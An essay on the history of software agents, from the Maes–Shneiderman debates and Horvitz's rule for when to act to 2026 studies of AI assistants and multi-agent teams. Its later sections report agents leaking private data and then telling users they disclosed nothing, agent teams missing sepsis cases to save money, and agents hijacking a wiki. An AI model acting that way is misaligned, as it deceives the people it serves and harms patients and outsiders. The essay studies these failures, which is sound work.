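Maes and Shneiderman debated at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference in January 1997 and at CHI 97, a conference on human-computer interaction, in March. In her written position for the second debate, in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes wrote that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage she was more conciliatory, calling the two approaches complementary because an agent could never predict every film she might want, and she would still need a good interface for looking films up herself. She also imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted the areas most likely to interest the user.

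Maes's best argument for delegation was that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she still wouldn't repair it, because she didn't want to bother with fixing cars. Better displays make a job easier, but the person still has to do it.

Comparing software to a mechanic flatters the software, however. A mechanic has training and can usually say what was wrong, and a driver soon notices if the car still won't start. Maes accepted a related limit when someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems. She said she had concentrated on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending web pages, where a mistake might mean a dull page. She believed it would be very hard to make agents that always did the right thing. Shneiderman replied that in emergencies people tend to switch off automation they cannot predict, even when it might have helped.

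They also argued about giving agents faces. Shneiderman quoted an older passage in which Maes had predicted agents with animated facial expressions, and said that there were two Pattie Maeses and he preferred "the newer one". Maes answered that the passage came from separate work on synthetic characters. She agreed that the most successful agents so far were practically invisible, and said that an agent did not need to look human. Her position had changed, though. The mail and calendar agents of 1993 had a cartoon face in the corner of the screen, which looked surprised when the user rejected a suggestion and pleased when an uncertain guess proved right.

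Shneiderman in turn offered to "concede half a point" on adaptation. He would accept adaptive algorithms "below the table", including collaborative filtering, as long as the interface above remained predictable. In a car, for example, the engine constantly adjusts to the temperature and fuel mixture, but the driver just turns the key and goes. He later described the goal as combining human control with more automation.

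The concession is smaller than it looks. An engine can adapt out of sight because every driver wants the same result from turning the key, but a film service adapts in order to change what it recommends, and its users see the difference. Shneiderman could ask for the buttons to stay in the same place, but the recommendations have to change as the service learns.

Maes thought people should answer for their agents just as they do for other software. A mishap at the second debate showed that assigning responsibility could be complicated. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent. Nearly all of his pictures were unusable because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as its user, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving too little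 feedback.

### Where Negroponte goes further than Maes

Negroponte's butler and Maes's agents both learn from experience with an individual, take the initiative, and are meant to give ordinary people the sort of help that only a privileged few could afford. Maes's calendar agent could learn whose invitations mattered to its user, which is a small part of what the butler does when he recognises a caller.

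But the butler does far more. He speaks for his employer, judges when to interrupt, and may tell a white lie. Maes's agents each handled one kind of task, and according to MIT News she acknowledged that they weren't very intelligent yet. The ones that came closest to representing someone were in Kasbah, a marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, go no lower than $9, and hold out for most of two months before dropping the price. The user set these limits explicitly and could lose at most $3 on the asking price. Negroponte wanted the agent to work out such limits from knowing its user, including where a mistake could cost much more.

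### Lanier's objections

Jaron Lanier thought that even modest agents could do harm. In *My Problem with Agents*, he feared that people would gradually adjust their lives to make agents look clever. Someone whose music agent sorts everything into categories may start to choose within those categories, and the agent's predictions then improve because the person has become simpler. He pointed out that many people already arranged their finances to suit the crude databases behind credit ratings.

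If he was right, an agent's accuracy is poor evidence that it understands its user. Accuracy that rises over several months could mean that the agent has learned the user's habits, or that the user has adapted to the agent. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how the user's choices would have developed without the agent.

Lanier also expected advertising agencies to become "counter-agent" agencies, which would learn how agents worked inside and design offers to attract them as flowers attract bees. Anyone without that knowledge would become invisible. The danger would grow once agents were choosing medicines or schools instead of songs. This threat differs from disloyalty, because an agent could follow its user's wishes faithfully and still be fooled.

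Maes replied to critics, including Lanier, on skill and control. She granted that people who leave repairs to a mechanic never learn about cars, but said she would rather learn about other things. She gave up control only over the details of the repair, and was happy to do so if the result was satisfactory and saved her time. This is a reasonable defence of delegating a chore, but it works less well for taste, since choosing music is not a chore in the same way. It also does not address the advertisers.

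### Horvitz's rule for when to act

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to join the two sides by combining automated help with direct manipulation. The software would assess in each case whether to step in. Mutlu still presents the paper in a 2026 university lecture as the foundational framework for systems that act on their own initiative.

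His test system, LookOut, worked with the mail and calendar program Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for them to check. If it could not identify a day, it showed the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

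Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: the software acts or does not act, and the user wants the action or does not. The software should act when acting has the higher expected value. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. The benefit is how much better acting is than doing nothing if the user wants it, and the harm is how much worse it is if they don't. Acting is then worthwhile if

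*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm

which rearranges to

*p* > harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

Horvitz gives the expected values and tells readers to set them equal and solve for *p*, which leads to this threshold. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 30, the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. If the harm rises to 90 because an interruption would disrupt a user who is concentrating on something else, the threshold rises to 0.9. When a user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help matters more, so the benefit of acting rises and the threshold falls.

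A third option is to ask the user first. Suppose acting still has a benefit of 10 or a harm of 30, while asking has a benefit of 4 if the user wants the action and a harm of 6 if they don't. Asking is then better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.6, and acting without asking is better than asking when *p* is above 0.8. These two thresholds resemble Maes's "tell-me" and "do-it" settings, but they are calculated from benefits and harms and apply to a probability. LookOut also let users set both thresholds directly.

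The rule gives Maes a principled reason for starting where mistakes do little harm, because an agent can be useful there before it is very accurate. It addresses only part of Shneiderman's case. He could count an unwanted action as a harm, but he also wanted users to know beforehand what the software would do, and a threshold that changes with their attention makes that harder to predict.

Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a "courteous butler" who withdraws when he notices that someone is too busy to answer. But LookOut's mistakes were easier to correct than those of Negroponte's butler. If LookOut wrongly stayed out of the way, the user could open the calendar by hand, and LookOut would record the message as needing scheduling. A butler who turns away an important call may not be corrected, because his employer doesn't know that anyone rang.

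## How the essay's claims have fared with AI assistants

### Why the butlers took so long

Software that learned its users' habits became common after 1997, but it mostly served the companies that ran it. Dave Karpf, in *On AI agents*, recalls that Negroponte and his Media Lab colleagues were promising software agents in the early 1990s, and that people got algorithmic feeds and endless scrolling instead. Facebook's feed adapts to each person to keep them on the site, and Amazon's recommendations do so to sell more. Karpf calls these systems "digital sales associates". They also reversed Negroponte's first claim, because he wanted fewer bits and feeds supply an endless stream of them.

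Karpf thinks that companies could have built proper agents decades ago, but investors saw little money in them. He therefore asks who will pay for the new digital butlers, and expects companies either to subsidise them by selling users' data or to charge more than most people can afford. A reader of his essay suggested that an agent planning a child's birthday party could instead take a cut from the venue and the baker. The agent would then have a conflict of interest, like an estate agent on commission.

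The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2026) explains the delay differently in *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, where he grades his forecasts from a 1993 paper and a 1996 paper written with Don Gentner. Both papers predicted that computers would infer what people wanted instead of obeying exact commands, but assumed that people would have to label and structure information before software could use it intelligently. Developers eventually succeeded by training models on huge amounts of unstructured text, and Nielsen admits that neither paper mentions machine learning.

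Nielsen's explanation fits butlers better. The prototypes of the 1990s were too limited to plan a party under any business model. Karpf's explanation fits recommendations better, because that technology already worked in the 1990s and companies could choose whose interests it served.

Negroponte recognized that research on learning was missing, but he imagined software that learned from one person over many years. Today's AI assistants are built on large language models, which learn from the writing of millions of people before anyone uses them. The assistants answer requests and, when they work as agents, carry out tasks.

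### Whether people prefer to delegate

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave 73 undergraduates sixteen small jobs on a website for managing posts and user accounts, such as editing a profile or deleting a post. One group had only the ordinary pages and forms. A second also had an AI assistant and could use it as they liked, while a third had instructions to rely on it as much as possible. These are the averages per task:

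| Group | Seconds | Clicks | Page changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages and forms only | 48.2 | 9.99 | 2.14 |
| Free choice | 51.9 | 8.05 | 1.91 |
| Told to rely on the assistant | 46.6 | 5.71 | 1.56 |

The assistant saved clicks, but the differences in time could easily have been due to chance. Etzioni and Weld's condition probably explains this. When a job takes less than a minute by hand, describing it to the assistant, waiting and checking the result take about as long.

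Roughly half the variation in how much people used the assistant came from differences between individuals. Some participants hardly used it even when told to. Participants as a whole did not clearly avoid it for riskier jobs. They sent an average of 0.39 messages for a deletion and 0.25 for an update, but the differences between types of task were not statistically significant. The number of messages is a crude measure, since someone who asks for confirmation sends more messages than someone who doesn't. The participants were also working in a system built for the experiment, where a mistaken deletion had no consequences for them. Still, Dizon and colleagues recommend building previews and confirmations into the agent, because designers can't assume that users will be cautious. Maes and Kozierok had left it to users to set a higher confidence threshold for deletions.

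In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) studied tasks closer to the larger ones Negroponte had in mind. They reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents, then watched 31 people use two of them, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots regularly, but none had used an agent. Each did two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

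Most participants managed the tasks and liked the agents. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. But 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an explanation, and some people blamed themselves. When it repeatedly asked one participant to sign in to Google Slides, they complained, "You're throwing the job back at me."

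The holiday task is the most revealing test of Negroponte's argument. Many people wanted to choose their own flights because their preferences about stops, departure times and frequent-flyer miles were too complicated to explain. Another participant objected that the agent had never asked whether they wanted one bed or two. A human travel agent who had known them for years wouldn't have needed to ask. A one-hour session shows how much people have to explain to an unfamiliar agent, but not whether they would delegate to one that knew them well. Shome and colleagues chose tasks they knew were feasible and did not compare using the agents with doing the work by hand. OpenAI has since absorbed Operator into a newer product, so the error count is probably out of date.

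Delegation has gone furthest in programming. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported in its stock-market prospectus that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. But volume is a poor measure of useful work. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that an earlier, eightfold increase was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a company survey of 130 employees that March, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output.

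Heavy use extends beyond Anthropic's staff, who are not typical workers. In a study of its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic puts average use at 20 hours a week. Programming suits delegation partly because programmers can run the code and undo changes, which preserves some of the safeguards of direct manipulation.

Other work has changed less. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI daily in August 2026 and 53% used it at least a few times a year. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports survey estimates that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of working hours in May and saved 2.2%. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort. All these figures include people who only ask questions,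 so they overstate delegation in Negroponte's sense.

Negroponte hoped that agents would extend a privileged kind of help to everyone. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) found that employees who use AI are more likely to have good jobs already. But Nielsen cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by about 30% among the least skilled and experienced. Assistants may therefore narrow the gaps among people who have them but do little for everyone else.

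### How well assistants know their users

Assistants can now store information from earlier conversations. Nielsen regards these memory features as the model of a user's intentions and history that he and Gentner asked for in 1996, but storing what users have said is easier than understanding them.

Researchers have only recently begun to test the difference with realistic material. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) introduces a benchmark made from real people's personal image archives, with the owners' comments and 2,508 sessions spanning more than six years. Its questions progress from recalling facts to inferring what the person is like and predicting what they would want. Negroponte's digital sister-in-law would have to make such predictions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether a personal agent can learn how one user likes to interact from the consequences of its own actions rather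 than from a ready-made history, which is how Negroponte's estate agent learned.

An assistant also has to judge when to use what it has stored. According to *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), personal information can make an answer distracting, intrusive or sycophantic. The researchers asked users to judge answers that drew on memory in different ways, then trained a model to predict those judgements. *PairPref* (2026) makes the related point that a memory can be on topic but inappropriate. For example, someone who has told an assistant about their divorce may not want it mentioned when they ask for a single-serving recipe.

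Negroponte assumed his butler would have this discretion. Sycophancy is much the same problem as the "bootlicker" he warned about in 1969, and an assistant with a better memory has more material to flatter with.

Negroponte's prediction that everyone would have a different interface has half come true. Assistants give people different answers to the same question, but nearly all of them use the same interface, an empty text box. Nielsen scored his own similar prediction at 50% and considered that generous.

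### Whether many agents cooperate

Negroponte's agents were supposed to be very good at communicating, and they would have to deal with each other and with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in four simulated settings by comparing one agent that served everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent.

In one setting, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one of them made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as teams of agents did, even though the agents in a team could message each other. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94–99% of cases, but it often ordered without waiting for messages, so the request was in the text it was working from in only 47–67% of cases.

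Paliskara and colleagues added a simple software check that blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of previously failed runs with the model Claude Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 46% when they repeated the runs unchanged. Putting one agent in charge of the checkout made almost no difference.

Decentralisation has more support in the clinic setting, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. With Opus 5, teams that could not send messages succeeded 81% of the time, against 69.5% for teams that could. The teams without messaging still shared patient notes and the calendar, so they could coordinate through their surroundings, much as Negroponte expected. Teams that could send messages succeeded 95% of the time once the researchers gave them common booking rules, compared with 84% for a single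 agent.

In a setting where researchers shared a computing budget, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all also fell, from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for a similar diffusion of responsibility in teams that shared a single goal, which is closer to Negroponte's picture of many programs serving one person.

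In the main test, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that caught 27 of them with no false alarms would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, and teams were more likely than single agents to miss sepsis cases in order to limit spending.

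With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. The pattern did not hold for a second task, recommending news articles, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all. A user therefore can't judge a team by how well one member behaves alone, or by how well the team handled a different task.

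Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the code. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but their result goes against the idea that coherent behaviour will emerge with nobody in charge.

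Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But *Agentic Visualization* (Dhanoa, Wolter and colleagues, 2025) lists coordination and brittle behaviour in unexpected situations among the problems that today's agents share with earlier ones.

### Trust and private information

An agent needs a lot of personal information to be useful. According to *GapLeak* (2026), an agent booking a single trip may need the user's itinerary, payment details and calendar, and the contact details of anyone travelling with them. Those companions may never have agreed to give the agent their information.

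An agent can reveal private facts without stating them. In one test in *AgentTell* (2026), an agent running on Claude opened a website's guide for premium subscribers, then told the user that it had not shared the name of their plan with the site. But the site's log showed which guide it had opened. The researchers recorded 4,663 sessions with leaks, and in 34.5% of them the agent's final message said that it had disclosed nothing personal. This happened with all six models they tested.

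Negroponte worried that a butler might testify against its employer. These agents disclosed information during ordinary work and then misinformed the employer about it. His proposal for a sealed agent at home would prevent the leak in the example, because the agent could download every guide and choose the right one privately.

Reading an agent's answer is not enough to detect such leaks. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that private data can also appear in database queries, in instructions to other software and in the record of a model's reasoning.

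Agents can also harm people who never chose to use them. Paliskara and colleagues cite two examples of serious harm from groups of agents: a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and another in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. The wiki incident happened in the spring, but the public did not learn of it until September. Paliskara and colleagues stress that this kind of misbehaviour arose even though the agents shared the goal of solving a security task.

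Such incidents expose a gap in Horvitz's rule for when software should act, because the rule weighs benefits and harms to the user but not harms to others, such as the owners of a hijacked wiki. The delay in disclosure also strengthens Shneiderman's objection about responsibility, since outsiders can't hold anyone responsible for an incident they haven't heard about.

### Language, speech and visible controls

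Shneiderman argued against natural-language interaction in 1997. He was right about the products of the time but wrong about the future of typed language. Nielsen gives a 95% rating to his own prediction that people would describe what they wanted instead of pointing at it. But he and Gentner also wrote in 1996 that normal conversation with a computer would remain science fiction for some time.

Shneiderman's doubts about speech have held up better. Some assistants now let people talk over them, but people still usually type to them. Smart speakers closely match Negroponte's forecast of a microphone behind a small hole in the plastic, but they are only one of many ways to use an assistant.

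Nielsen gives his own 23 forecasts an average score of 71%. He gives 90% to his prediction that users and computers would share control, though he adds that people need well-founded trust before they give an agent real autonomy. His prediction that turn-taking would end gets 60%, because chat windows brought it back. His lowest score is 25%, for expecting people to spend years becoming expert users. Nielsen acknowledges the conflict of interest in scoring himself, and he deducts nothing for lateness. By the same standard, Negroponte's 1989 forecast of secretaries and butlers inside the machine would also earn a respectable score, although it missed its deadline by decades.

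Shneiderman still favors visible controls. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026), he argues that a blank text box gives too little guidance to people who are unsure what they want. He points out that ChatGPT has 25 built-in writing styles that most users don't know about. In his design, people would still begin by typing a request, but they could also choose a goal, style, tone and format from a panel beside it. AI could set the defaults and make recommendations, which extends the concession he made to Maes in 1997.

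Shneiderman offers no test of the design, but Shome and colleagues' study supports his diagnosis. Their participants were unsure what the agents could do, and some felt their first prompt had to be perfect. Shneiderman also hopes that removing the suggestion of a human-like agent would make users' responsibility clearer. Chirag Shah, who studies information seeking, told him that calling AI just a tool understates its effects, because a hammer doesn't change what people believe they know.

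A panel of this kind mainly helps people state and refine a request, and is less useful when an agent has already spent twenty minutes on the wrong task. Participants in Shome and colleagues' study also wanted controls for that situation, and one asked for a pause button.
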